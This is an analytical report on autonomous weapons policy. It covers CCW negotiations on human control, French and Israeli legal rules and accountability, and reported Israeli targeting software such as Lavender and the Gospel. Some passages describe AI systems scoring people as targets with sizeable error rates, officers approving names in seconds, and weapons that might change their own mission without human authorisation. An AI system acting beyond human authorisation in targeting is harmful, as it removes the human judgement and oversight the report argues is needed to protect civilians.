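The chair offered the reversed phrase as a package with a second sentence to balance it. Ireland and Israel each proposed a different second sentence. The answers in the last two rows of the table are inferences from the wording and from delegates' comments on it.

| | Chair's draft | Ireland's proposal | Israel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compliance with international law, in particular IHL | The same, naming distinction, proportionality and precautions | Compliance with IHL only |
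| Form of control | Direct or indirect | Direct or indirect, not necessarily constant | Direct or indirect |
| Condition | People determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply | People keep the judgement needed to determine this and the capacity to act on it | The use will comply |
| Is a judgement before activation enough? | Apparently yes | Only while people can still act on it | Yes, if the use is lawful |
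| Must a person be able to act later? | Not under this paragraph | Yes | Not under this paragraph |

The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use of the weapon will comply with IHL. The chair wanted to make clear that indirect control is permissible only where people have exercised judgement. Pakistan warned that, because of the proviso, a state could meet the requirement by making this determination in good faith before launch, and would then have nothing more to do, whatever the weapon did next. New Zealand had a similar concern and suggested requiring that the use be "carried out in compliance" with IHL. The ICRC agreed that compliance should not stop at the determination.

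Ireland distinguished human judgement from the form of control. However people exercised control, they would have to retain the necessary judgement and "the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said the aim was to prevent "a single pre-activation determination standing in for human judgment indefinitely". The longer a weapon operates on its own, the less reliable an assessment made before launch becomes as a guide to conditions at the moment of attack.

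The strongest opposition came from states concerned about air defence. Singapore pointed out that incoming threats can arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. It also thought the proposal implied constant control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. Germany liked the sentence but wanted to cut "throughout the operation of the system" for a similar reason. Norway read the words more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the system at that point. It proposed adding "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

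The air-defence case is less of a problem on Norway's reading than Singapore suggested. A crew cannot review each shot, but it can switch the gun to manual when an airliner appears on the radar. The proposal would be much harder to satisfy for a munition that flies for two hours without a radio link. The crew could still set a short time limit or a narrow area before launch, but could not act on anything it learned afterwards.

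The United States had also said that people should "give effect" to their judgements, including through measures taken before use. Pakistan identified the underlying disagreement when it said this was not enough if it meant only that personnel acted with care. A careful commander may still have a weapon that nobody has the capacity to stop.

**Israel** had serious concerns about the Irish text and based its proposal on the chair's. Its version removed the wording about human determinations and accepted either form of control, provided only that the weapon's use is lawful under IHL. Its delegate argued that the chair's version might require a human determination in each specific use, which would contradict indirect control, and that the paragraph should address the legal outcome, not how people reach it.

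Suppose officers study the valley at noon, correctly find no civilians near the suspected launch sites, and activate the weapon. At one o'clock a bus full of evacuees stops beside a launcher. The noon determination appears to satisfy the chair's sentence. Ireland's version would also require that someone could still hold the weapon back. Under Israel's amendment, the answer depends on whether the use complies with IHL, and therefore on how much reassessment constant care requires, which is the point in dispute. Because the amended paragraph would permit any form of control so long as the attack is lawful, it would add almost nothing to existing law. Israel might not mind this, since it considers that law sufficient.

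France's position was between the two. It said it could support the chair's paragraphs as they stood but also found parts of the Irish and British proposals promising. It liked the ideas that judgement is separate from the form of control, that commanders must be able to judge the weapon's effects, and that they then act on this judgement. It did not single out the words about the whole operation of the system. However, its 2024 conditions included being able to monitor a system during deployment, which is closer to Ireland's text than to the chair's.

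### Tools or obligations

A general sentence on control leaves a great deal open, so much depends on the measures that follow it. The list under discussion on 1 September had four:

- a responsible chain of command assesses the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets
- people can limit those effects by restricting the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
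- the system does not substantially change its target or mission parameters unless a person makes or authorises the change
- people can deactivate or neutralise the system in time

France said that such measures depend on the context and are "not always all necessary". The quotation is from the interpreter, and the 2024 submission contains no equally plain statement. Under the joint text attached to that submission, states should retain human control "at all times, in all circumstances". The two statements are compatible if states must always retain control but may vary how they exercise it. South Korea, Canada and the Czech Republic also declined to treat the listed measures as cumulative obligations.

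Israel wanted to write this flexibility into the text by introducing the list with measures that "can include, where appropriate, the following". Ireland wanted the opening to stay mandatory, because otherwise the GGE would only have restated IHL. The ICRC argued that all the measures are necessary for autonomous weapons, even though their details vary. The list sets no maximum area or duration, and two of its items require only that users be able to do something. The ICRC's position is persuasive for limits on targets, time and area, which commanders already set for existing weapons. It is less persuasive for deactivation because, as India noted, users may not always be able to deactivate a weapon in time.

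The chair had also deleted a limit on the number of engagements. Egypt called the limit one of the few safeguards in the text that could be counted and verified. Norway wanted it back as a practical way to make a weapon stop for reauthorisation after a set number of strikes. The Czech delegate answered that a defensive system may have to engage many incoming threats in a very short time, and that the number of engagements alone is little indication of whether its use is lawful. Germany thought the reference to the scale of the operation covered the number of engagements.

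France and Israel differ more clearly on changes to the mission. Israel asked the chair to delete the requirement that a human authorise such changes, and to forbid only those made "in a way that would violate IHL". It reasoned that lawful updates may occur within predefined legal and technical limits without a person being involved at the time. France wants people to approve any substantial modification, and its proposed ban covers weapons that can modify their mission framework without human validation. Israel's wording would have allowed a weapon to change its mission without human approval as long as the result was lawful.

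### What the GGE adopted

The revised draft of 3 September renumbered the paragraphs and settled some of the smaller disputes. The chair replaced "international law, in particular IHL" with the wording of the CCW's preamble on international law applicable in armed conflict, which Israel had been willing to consider. He also replaced "substantially" with "material" in the limit on changes to mission parameters, because he found the older term ambiguous. New Zealand had suggested "materially" to catch small changes with important consequences. France accepted this draft, describing it as a collection of elements and not a treaty, according to the United Nations transcript.

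The final report, which the GGE adopted by consensus the next day, uses "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that the chair presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week and described control and human judgment as required to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. The report also specifies how people exercise them and lists relevant measures, including the limit in paragraph 36(d) on changing mission parameters. Another requirement is that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a LAWS in different circumstances. This resembles France's condition about understanding the system, while Israel had denied that predictability is a rule of IHL.

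The chair's summary did not mention the distinctive part of Ireland's proposal, a capacity to act on a judgement throughout the operation. Austria welcomed the common understanding but said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The report's use of the word "requirement" did not settle the legal argument. Shortly before the report was adopted, Turkey said for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not call for constant direct control. It added that provisions containing "must" bind each state, including those outside Additional Protocol I, only to the extent of its existing obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Israel is also outside the Protocol and could read the report the same way. At the preparatory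 meeting, Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL but said states should decide for themselves what form it takes.

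## National rules, legal review and responsibility

The GGE's September 2026 report calls for control and human judgment but leaves each state to organise them. France has published two ethics opinions, a legal manual and an outline of how a weapon enters service. Israel has published less, mainly court rulings, government reports and short military statements. Neither country publishes the operation orders that set out what officers may strike.

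### From design to firing in France

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) describes who handles a French weapon from development to use. A project owner, the armed forces and industry share the development work, and the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Instruction N° 1618/ARM/CAB sur le déroulement des opérations d'armement* (2019) specifies what they must do in each phase. The chief of staff of the army, navy or air force then decides whether to commission the weapon, after consulting the Chief of the Defence Staff. The order for each operation sets out the chain of responsibility for opening fire.

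Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges France to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. French procedures spread this review over preparation, production and operational use. Reviewers must reassess a weapon if an innovation changes its functions enough to call the earlier opinion into question. For example, the earlier approval would be of very little use if an update let a munition choose among several vehicles when it previously followed only the one its crew had picked.

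Officers have the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Manual of the Law of Military Operations* (2022) for the conduct of operations. The ministry's Legal Affairs Directorate edited it with the Joint Defence Staff, and the Lieber Institute's *A New Silenus Box* (2023) recommends it as a guide for French legal advisers. The armed forces also have their own Operational Legal Unit, whose head took part in the interview *To respect and ensure respect for IHL* (2022).

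### Why the ethics committee rejected fully autonomous weapons

The armed forces minister created the committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it about autonomous weapons the same day. The minister nominates its 18 members, who in 2021 included a former chief of the defence staff, a neurologist and an aerospace research engineer.

The Defence Ethics Committee gave four reasons for rejecting fully autonomous weapons, which it defined much as the later joint text does:

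- They would break the chain of command.
- They would conflict with the constitutional principle that France's leaders may freely dispose of the armed forces.
- They would offer no assurance of compliance with IHL. The committee gave the example of an armed person with an adult's build and a child's features. Soldiers do not resolve this dilemma the same way every time, so a programmer has no settled answer to copy.
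- They would contradict the honour, dignity and restraint that French soldiers commit themselves to, and might cause an "identity crisis or cohesion meltdown" in the forces.

The argument about command is probably the most durable of the four, because a weapon that rewrites its own mission takes a decision away from the commander however accurate it is. The IHL argument weakens if software improves.

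Despite this flat rejection, the committee could not rule out exceptional cases in which overriding a weapon's specifications would bring a military advantage and be acceptable to commanders. It therefore wanted technical and organisational safeguards to separate the two categories of weapon, because it did not think proper use alone was enough.

The committee would allow partially autonomous weapons under five conditions, which it called the "5 Cs":

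- **Command:** a clear chain of responsibility and control.
- **Risk control:** risk analysis, validation and feedback from operations.
- **Compliance:** legal checks throughout the weapon's life.
- **Competence:** training for soldiers and awareness among the authorities.
- **Confidence:** testing of the critical functions and control over hardware and software.

The guidelines under these headings are more specific. Commanders should set a framework for every mission, a requirement that also appears in France's later conditions for human control. Only the chain of command may cancel a mission in progress or change its targets. If an urgent situation calls for a new framework, the chain of command must explicitly validate it. One weapon may not give another a mission outside the framework without approval. The committee also wanted machine learning used only offline, so that people control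 the data and any changes to the system.

The measures the committee listed for taking back control were constant communication, a device to abort the manoeuvre and self-destruction if the link fails. It treated a shutdown device as one of several possible safeguards and asked for emergency deactivation only "if necessary".

### The 2025 opinion on military AI

The 2021 opinion excluded decision-support software because such software is not lethal in itself. The committee addressed military AI more broadly in January 2025, in the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies by the French Armed Forces*.

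The committee argued that an AI technology is not a weapon in itself, so a treaty cannot prohibit it as an unlawful weapon. Certain uses may still be illegal, for instance if nobody can limit their effects. The committee recommended a full legal review whenever the armed forces develop AI or build it into a system they use, particularly for identification, classification or opening fire. This recommendation would cover software that only lists targets, which the Geneva text does not cover.

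The committee wrote that judging the risks, and accepting or refusing them, must be left to humans. Officers keep the right to decide differently from the system. Their doubts are legitimate even if based on intuition, and an officer with doubts should verify the system's result "whenever possible".

The opinion also considers high-intensity combat, such as an attack by more missiles or drones than a crew can follow, in which commanders may need to automate some tasks. The committee wanted decision-support tools robust enough to offer reliable "instinctive solutions" to a decision-maker suffering cognitive overload. An officer in that state is least able to use the right to disagree. The committee proposed training, and systems whose level of automation commanders can adjust, but neither gives the officer more time.

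### Whether the opinions bind anyone

The committee's opinions are not binding by themselves, since its task is to inform political and military authorities and it cannot issue orders. After the first opinion, ActuIA reported that the ministry would study it and that the minister would comment once the departments had absorbed its conclusions. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), a committee member, noted in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* that the committee reports directly to the minister, who can issue orders.

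Some of what the committee wrote is binding because it restates existing law, including Article 36 and the war crimes provisions of the French Penal Code. Other parts are only advice, so an officer who let a weapon learn during a mission would go against the committee's recommendation but would break a rule only if a law, regulation or order also forbade it.

The ministry's 2019 procurement instruction predates both opinions, and its instruction of 18 January 2024, which set out an AI strategy for all the ministry's services, came a year before the second, so these directives do not simply turn the opinions into orders. In the second opinion, the committee describes the 2024 instruction's aim as accelerating the use of AI in defence, but does not cite any targeting rule from it.

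The French government stated its general policy in December 2024, in reply to a written question from the opposition deputy Le Gall (2024), *Position de la France concernant les systèmes d'armes autonomes*. It named three principles for military AI: respect for international law, the responsibility of human command, and appropriate human control over weapon systems. These match the committee's main themes. But a parliamentary answer states policy, and a court could not convict an officer for departing from it.

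### AMIAD

The Ministerial Agency for Artificial Intelligence in Defence (AMIAD) was created on 1 May 2024. According to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces opinion, its purpose is to guarantee the ministry's sovereign control over AI technologies so that the armed forces do not have to depend on others' systems.

AMIAD presented several tools at the Eurosatory arms fair in 2024. DeMAIA helps the crew of a Griffon armoured vehicle monitor six cameras by drawing a red rectangle around people or equipment up to three kilometres away. Oreille d'or ("golden ear") sorts acoustic recordings so operators can concentrate on the relevant signals. The others translate speech without a network, identify spare parts from a photograph, detect deepfakes and show instructors which student pilots are struggling. Only DeMAIA is close to targeting, and it detects people and equipment without deciding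 whether they may be attacked.

The opinion gives AMIAD no role in approving strikes. Having the developer inside the ministry should make it easier for investigators to obtain the code and training data after a mistake, but it also means the ministry has to review the legality of its own product.

### Israel's published rules

Israel has published much less than France about who decides that a system is ready for use. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it. In 2019 it joined the consensus on eleven guiding principles for LAWS, one of which calls for legal review of new weapons "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". That wording leaves open whether states outside the Protocol must conduct such reviews. It is also uncertain whether software that proposes targets counts as a means or method of warfare and so needs a review.

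More is known about how strikes are approved. A 2015 Israeli government report on the 2014 war in Gaza describes a process in which legal advisers examine planned targets before an authorised commander approves the strike. The advisers answer to the Military Advocate General, the head of the military's legal service, not to the commander they advise. This is a safeguard for planned strikes, but lawyers have far less time to examine a target that appears during fighting.

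In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, the military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and described its information systems as tools for analysts. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions and any further military restrictions. It said its procedures also require each target to be assessed separately for expected military advantage and civilian harm.

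Israel's Supreme Court set a legal standard for checking targets in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. The army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information before it attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities, and it may not kill someone it could stop by less harmful means, such as arrest. After an attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the target correctly, and compensation may be due if the victim was innocent.

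### Orders known only from the press

The orders that applied these rules in the latest war are not public. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces had complied with the law.

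The reported order and the published rule could both be genuine. A ceiling of 20 determines which officer may approve a strike. That officer must still weigh the expected harm against the value of the particular target. Killing 15 civilians to reach one junior fighter could be within the officer's authority and still be disproportionate. Under pressure, however, officers may treat the ceiling as permission. The published rules cannot show how often this happened.

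### A strike on the wrong man

Suppose a fighter sells a mobile phone to a pharmacist, and a week later software still links the phone to the fighter. An officer sees the match and approves a strike, which kills the pharmacist. Such a mistake is not automatically unlawful. If nothing available to the officer pointed to the sale and the officer made every feasible check, the attack may have complied with the rule on precautions. If the file contained a report of the sale that the officer did not open, the attack was probably unlawful.

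An unlawful attack is not necessarily a crime, however. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction, and a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who sincerely mistook the pharmacist for the fighter did not intend to attack a civilian, so a conviction for that war crime is unlikely even if the officer was careless.

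French law offers another route, because the Penal Code punishes some offences of recklessness or negligence. Courts judge the person's diligence in light of their role, their powers and the means they had. An officer who had the report on file and ten minutes to read it would be in a worse position than one who had ten seconds. The officer's right to overrule the system also makes reliance on its output a poor excuse.

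In Israel, a fact-finding body under the General Staff examines exceptional incidents, and the Military Advocate General then decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The Military Advocate General's office also decides whether to prosecute and supplies the lawyers who advise on strikes, which critics regard as a conflict of interest.

The military's response to the killing of seven World Central Kitchen aid workers on 1 April 2024 suggests the likely outcome. The military found that its forces had wrongly believed there were gunmen in the aid convoy and had broken standard procedures. Within days, it dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. The published findings concerned human error, not targeting software, but the pharmacist's case would raise much the same questions.

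Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, which limits its use here because an officer's honest mistake may not be a crime.

Commanders can still be liable for their own decisions. Under the French Penal Code, people who only created the situation that allowed the damage are liable if they deliberately broke a specific duty of care or exposed others to a particularly serious risk that they must have known about. This might apply to a commander who had read test results showing frequent errors with second-hand phones and still told officers to approve every match. In Israel, the Turkel Commission, a state inquiry, recommended in 2013 that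 the law expressly make commanders responsible for their subordinates' war crimes.

Developers are harder to prosecute. The 2025 opinion calls for clearly defined responsibilities for manufacturers, programmers and even annotators, the people who label training data. But an accomplice under the French Penal Code must have helped knowingly, and a programmer whose model confuses two phone users has not knowingly helped to kill a civilian. French courts can convict companies but not the state. If AMIAD had built the software, probably only individual employees could be prosecuted, because AMIAD is part of the ministry. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try only individuals, not companies.

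A supplier can also face consequences without a trial. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud. Microsoft acted under its own terms of use, and no court had found it liable for a strike.

**The state** remains responsible under international law whether or not anyone goes to prison. The joint text that France attached to its 2024 submission says that states can be held responsible for violations that result from developing or using prohibited autonomous weapons. The pharmacist's family would find it much harder to enforce that responsibility in a national court. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held in 2010 that military operations, by their nature, do not make the state liable for damages unless a statute provides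 for it. Israeli law also exempts the state from civil liability for acts of war. The 2006 ruling mentions compensation in appropriate cases, but the family would first have to overcome that exemption.

### Does autonomy leave nobody responsible?

President Macron argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would "abolish all accountability", as Jeangène Vilmer recalls. EGE's *Robotisation du champ de bataille*, a student report from the French School of Economic Warfare, argues that a machine can carry out the physical act of a crime but cannot form the intention to commit one. It adds that a commander could not be held responsible for a fully autonomous machine, because only the machine's internal algorithms guide it.

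Jeangène Vilmer's reply concerns partially autonomous weapons. He accepts that manufacturers, programmers, contractors and commanders all have some control, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible. Quoting the lawyer Marco Sassòli, he says that autonomous decision-making does not "break the causal chain allowing attribution and responsibility". He compares the problem to the crash of a plane on autopilot, after which investigators still look for the people at fault.

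The student report goes too far when it clears the commander. Somebody decided to switch the machine on, and a commander who released a weapon knowing that it could rewrite its own mission would have to answer for that decision. Jeangène Vilmer is right about causation, but that does not establish guilt. A prosecutor can trace the pharmacist's death to the officer, the commander and the programmer and still find that each was at worst careless.

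This gap existed before AI, since an officer who misreads a paper map can also kill the wrong person without committing a war crime. Software widens it by dividing one mistake among more people, each of whom may have had good reason to trust the others. France can partly close the gap with its law on negligence. Command responsibility does less to close it, at least under Article 28, because that article requires a crime by someone under the commander, and there may not have been one.

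The Defence Ethics Committee imagined an automatic gun like the Phalanx destroying a non-hostile aircraft. Investigators would have to ask who decided to use the system in that environment, whether they knew about the possible error, and whether the designers had documented the risk. The committee wanted the armed forces to map each person's responsibilities before any incident, without trying to predict what a court would decide. In a 2021 paper for the CCW GGE, France also proposed national measures to keep both the operator and the command accountable.

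EGE would also require systems to keep traceable records so that investigators can reconstruct how a decision was made. It suggests insurance to compensate victims when blaming an individual is impossible or disproportionate. Records seem more urgent, because without a log of what the officer in the pharmacist's case saw and for how long, nobody could tell whether that officer had been careful.

### Proceedings in The Hague and Paris

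In November 2024 ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The main allegations concern starvation and the denial of aid. The judges also found reasonable grounds to hold both men responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks intentionally directed at civilians, but on the material they had, they could identify only two such incidents. This shows how hard it is to establish a superior's responsibility for such attacks, since prosecutors must also prove that the attack was intentional. A strike that followed a wrong recommendation from software would be harder to prosecute on this basis. Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction, and in April 2025 the appeals judges ordered the lower chamber to examine its challenge again.

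A French court could also examine an Israeli strike. In June 2025 the grandmother of two French children filed a criminal complaint in Paris over the air strike that killed them in October 2023 in the house where they were sheltering in northern Gaza. To decide whether the attack was intentional, a judge would need to know why the military chose that house and who approved the strike, but the records of those decisions are in Israel.

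## How software proposes targets in the Israeli and French armed forces

Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that in Gaza, software often proposed a building, or the person expected inside it, as a target before any commander considered a strike. The French armed forces also use software to search intelligence for people and equipment, but very little is public about how they use it in strikes.

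### From intercepted calls to a list of names

The software first turns data such as phone records, photographs, drone video and social media contacts into features, which are measurable facts about a person or a building. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave examples of suspicious features. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, according to *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists.

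An algorithm then learns which features known militants have in common. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the method is probably *positive unlabelled learning*, based on a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Engineers give the algorithm one group of people whom the army already regards as militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The algorithm scores everyone in the larger group by their resemblance to the smaller one. The pharmacist who bought a fighter's phone might score highly because of calls the fighter made on it.

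This method makes false alarms hard to count. The larger group is mostly civilians but also contains some unknown militants, so the developers have no confirmed civilians to test the software against. Somebody has to check a sample of names by hand to find out how often the software is wrong.

Software that searches images works in a similar way. Engineers train it on labelled pictures of rocket launchers, for example, and it then marks the parts of a new image that look most like a launcher.

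Finally, officers choose a threshold score, and the software sends analysts everything above it. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the head of data science said of his unit's tool.

### What happens when officers lower the threshold

Suppose a territory has one million adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The figures below are invented, but any scoring system of this kind involves the same trade-off.

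| Threshold | Fighters listed | Fighters missed | Civilians listed | Length of list | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 970 | 12,970 | 7% |
| 80 | 24,000 | 6,000 | 9,700 | 33,700 | 29% |
| 70 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 29,100 | 56,100 | 52% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 adds 15,000 fighters to the list, but also about 28,000 civilians. At 70 the software still leaves out 97% of civilians, yet most people on the list are civilians because they outnumber fighters in the population by more than thirty to one. An error rate measured at one threshold therefore does not apply at another.

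### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Much of what is known about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), which drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the system recommends, among other things, the homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. One former officer said a person looks over each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it.

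The new technology was meant to produce targets faster. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the AI-based system it used in the 2021 war produced 100 a day. In earlier operations, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the air force ran out of valuable targets after a few weeks at most. By 10 November 2023, the military had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or more than 400 a day. In 2014, it attacked between 5,266 and 6,231 in 51 days, or at most about 120 a day. The military has not said how many of the 15,000 came from the Gospel.

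Some of the pressure to strike more targets came from the government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported 1,500 strikes, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel argues that AI made up the shortfall and made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate lawful decisions.

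Human decisions also shaped the list. By the military's count, half of the targets in the first five days were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Intelligence sources said the main purpose of attacking them was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas, while the air force said each attack had a legitimate military target. People had created the "power targets" category years before and decided how often to use it. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, similarly told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning.

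### Lavender and the rating of people

Before the war, the Israeli army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders whom it might kill in their homes, and officers built the case against each of them by hand. +972 Magazine reports that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. Nobody had tracked most of the junior members, so the army turned to the Lavender software, which it had previously used only as an auxiliary tool.

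Six intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender, a system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections by hand and found that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure it belonged to a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

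The sources also said that Lavender had mistakenly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said that most of the errors came from phones that had changed hands.

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, and the Lieber Institute similarly suggests that the military may have misidentified thousands of civilians. The true number could be much higher. B. said that when the officers ran short of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold, while superiors shouted at them to bring more. The list of 37,000 names also dates from a time when the threshold was low. If the staff checked their sample at a higher threshold, the sample's error rate would understate the errors on that list.

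The staff's standard for a correct result was also a problem, because they checked for links to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil administration. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry whom he did not consider militants. A checker who used an equally loose definition would have counted the marking of a civil defence worker as correct, although the law normally protects such workers as civilians. Lavender marked 37,000 people, but nobody has published how many of them the military attacked.

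### How many civilians an officer could put at risk

One source said that officers were allowed to kill up to 20 civilians along with each junior militant, and another said 15. An order of 7 October 2023, reported by the *New York Times*, supports the higher figure. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week, which made attacks on family homes very difficult, and that it later rose again. For a brigade or battalion commander, the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths, and a source said it accepted about 300 in the strike that killed the Hamas commander Ayman Nofal.

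These limits determine how much harm Lavender's errors can do, though they do not come from Lavender itself. A limit of zero would have barred the army from bombing a wrongly marked man at home with his children, whereas a limit of 15 allowed a strike that could kill the whole family. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants to save expensive munitions, so a strike usually destroyed the entire house.

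### Finding the person and counting the neighbours

Surveillance data links almost everyone in Gaza to a family home, and tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?" alert an officer when a marked person arrives there. One officer told +972 Magazine that he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The army sometimes bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again.

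Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The organization considers phone location too imprecise for such strikes, because the signal gives only an approximate position and people in a war often lend, lose or replace their phones.

The Israeli military also needs to know how many civilians are near a target. Another tool divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones to estimate how many residents had left each one. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be related data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Israel had cut Gaza's electricity, so a crowded building could have looked almost empty if the phones inside had run out of power. A strike approved under a limit of 15 civilian deaths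 might then have killed 30.

Another system, Fire Factory, helps plan air strikes quickly. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute in Barcelona, dates Fire Factory's first use in combat to the 2021 war in Gaza.

### Who the witnesses were and what nobody can check

All these officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check their ranks or what each saw. Their accounts also differ. One source said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two, while others said general approval to use Lavender came only after about two weeks. People who served in different operations rooms might well remember different things, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say how long the reported practice lasted.

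The witnesses seem to hold differing views. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source defended relying on Lavender, saying that in wartime nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant. Several blamed Hamas for placing fighters and tunnels among civilians.

In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, the journalist who wrote both investigations, and Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and hid their identities because the soldiers feared retaliation. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) quotes one officer as speaking of "mass killing on an industrial scale". The film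 adds witnesses but does not fully corroborate the earlier reports, because some of the testimony had already appeared in them.

No outsider has inspected the software. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems, although the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The tools' existence and general design are well established, partly from a book and a lecture by Israeli officers, but the claims about 20-second checks and the sample result depend on witness testimony.

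### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published their fullest reply in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF (2024) rejects as "completely false" both the claim that the Gospel and Lavender use AI to select targets autonomously and the claim that the military uses them for unlawful strikes.

According to the IDF, the Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. An analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, consult other sources where relevant and decide whether the object meets the legal definition of a military objective. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target.

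The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that inclusion in the database is not enough to identify someone as a target. It had earlier told the *Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

The IDF says neither tool issues orders or decides on attacks. An operational commander, rather than the analysts who identify a target, decides whether to strike it. The commander may not approve strikes by category. The IDF also says the tools reduce errors. According to The Jerusalem Post, it told the *Washington Post* that they had "minimized collateral damage".

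The IDF also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It said that most of its munitions were precision-guided, and that the aircraft's computer calculates an accurate release point for unguided bombs. After the film's premiere, the IDF said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reported that on 1 October the IDF denied having approved strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or having let AI select targets.

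Much of this reply describes what procedures require, while the witnesses described what officers did in the first weeks of the war. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on each target even if written procedures required them to examine every one. But the witnesses also said the army had formally permitted officers to skip the examination, which contradicts the reply. An order giving this permission would settle the matter, but if one exists, it is not public.

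Some of the IDF's wording is also hard to reconcile with its officers' earlier statements. In April 2024 the IDF denied using AI to predict who is a militant, but its head of data science had already presented a tool that ranked people in much this way. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. In November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson praised the Gospel for using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but the IDF now says the Gospel cannot generate targets on its own.

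The reply is stronger on civilian casualty estimates. As The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues, calculating the expected deaths does not prove that an army wants them, since proportionality requires such an estimate. In the same article, cyber intelligence expert Matías Rott gives the example of software that shows planners how to attack a building from the side facing open ground. This defence depends on the limits on civilian deaths being low and the estimates being accurate, and the witnesses dispute both.

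### Evidence from 2025 and the suppliers' decisions

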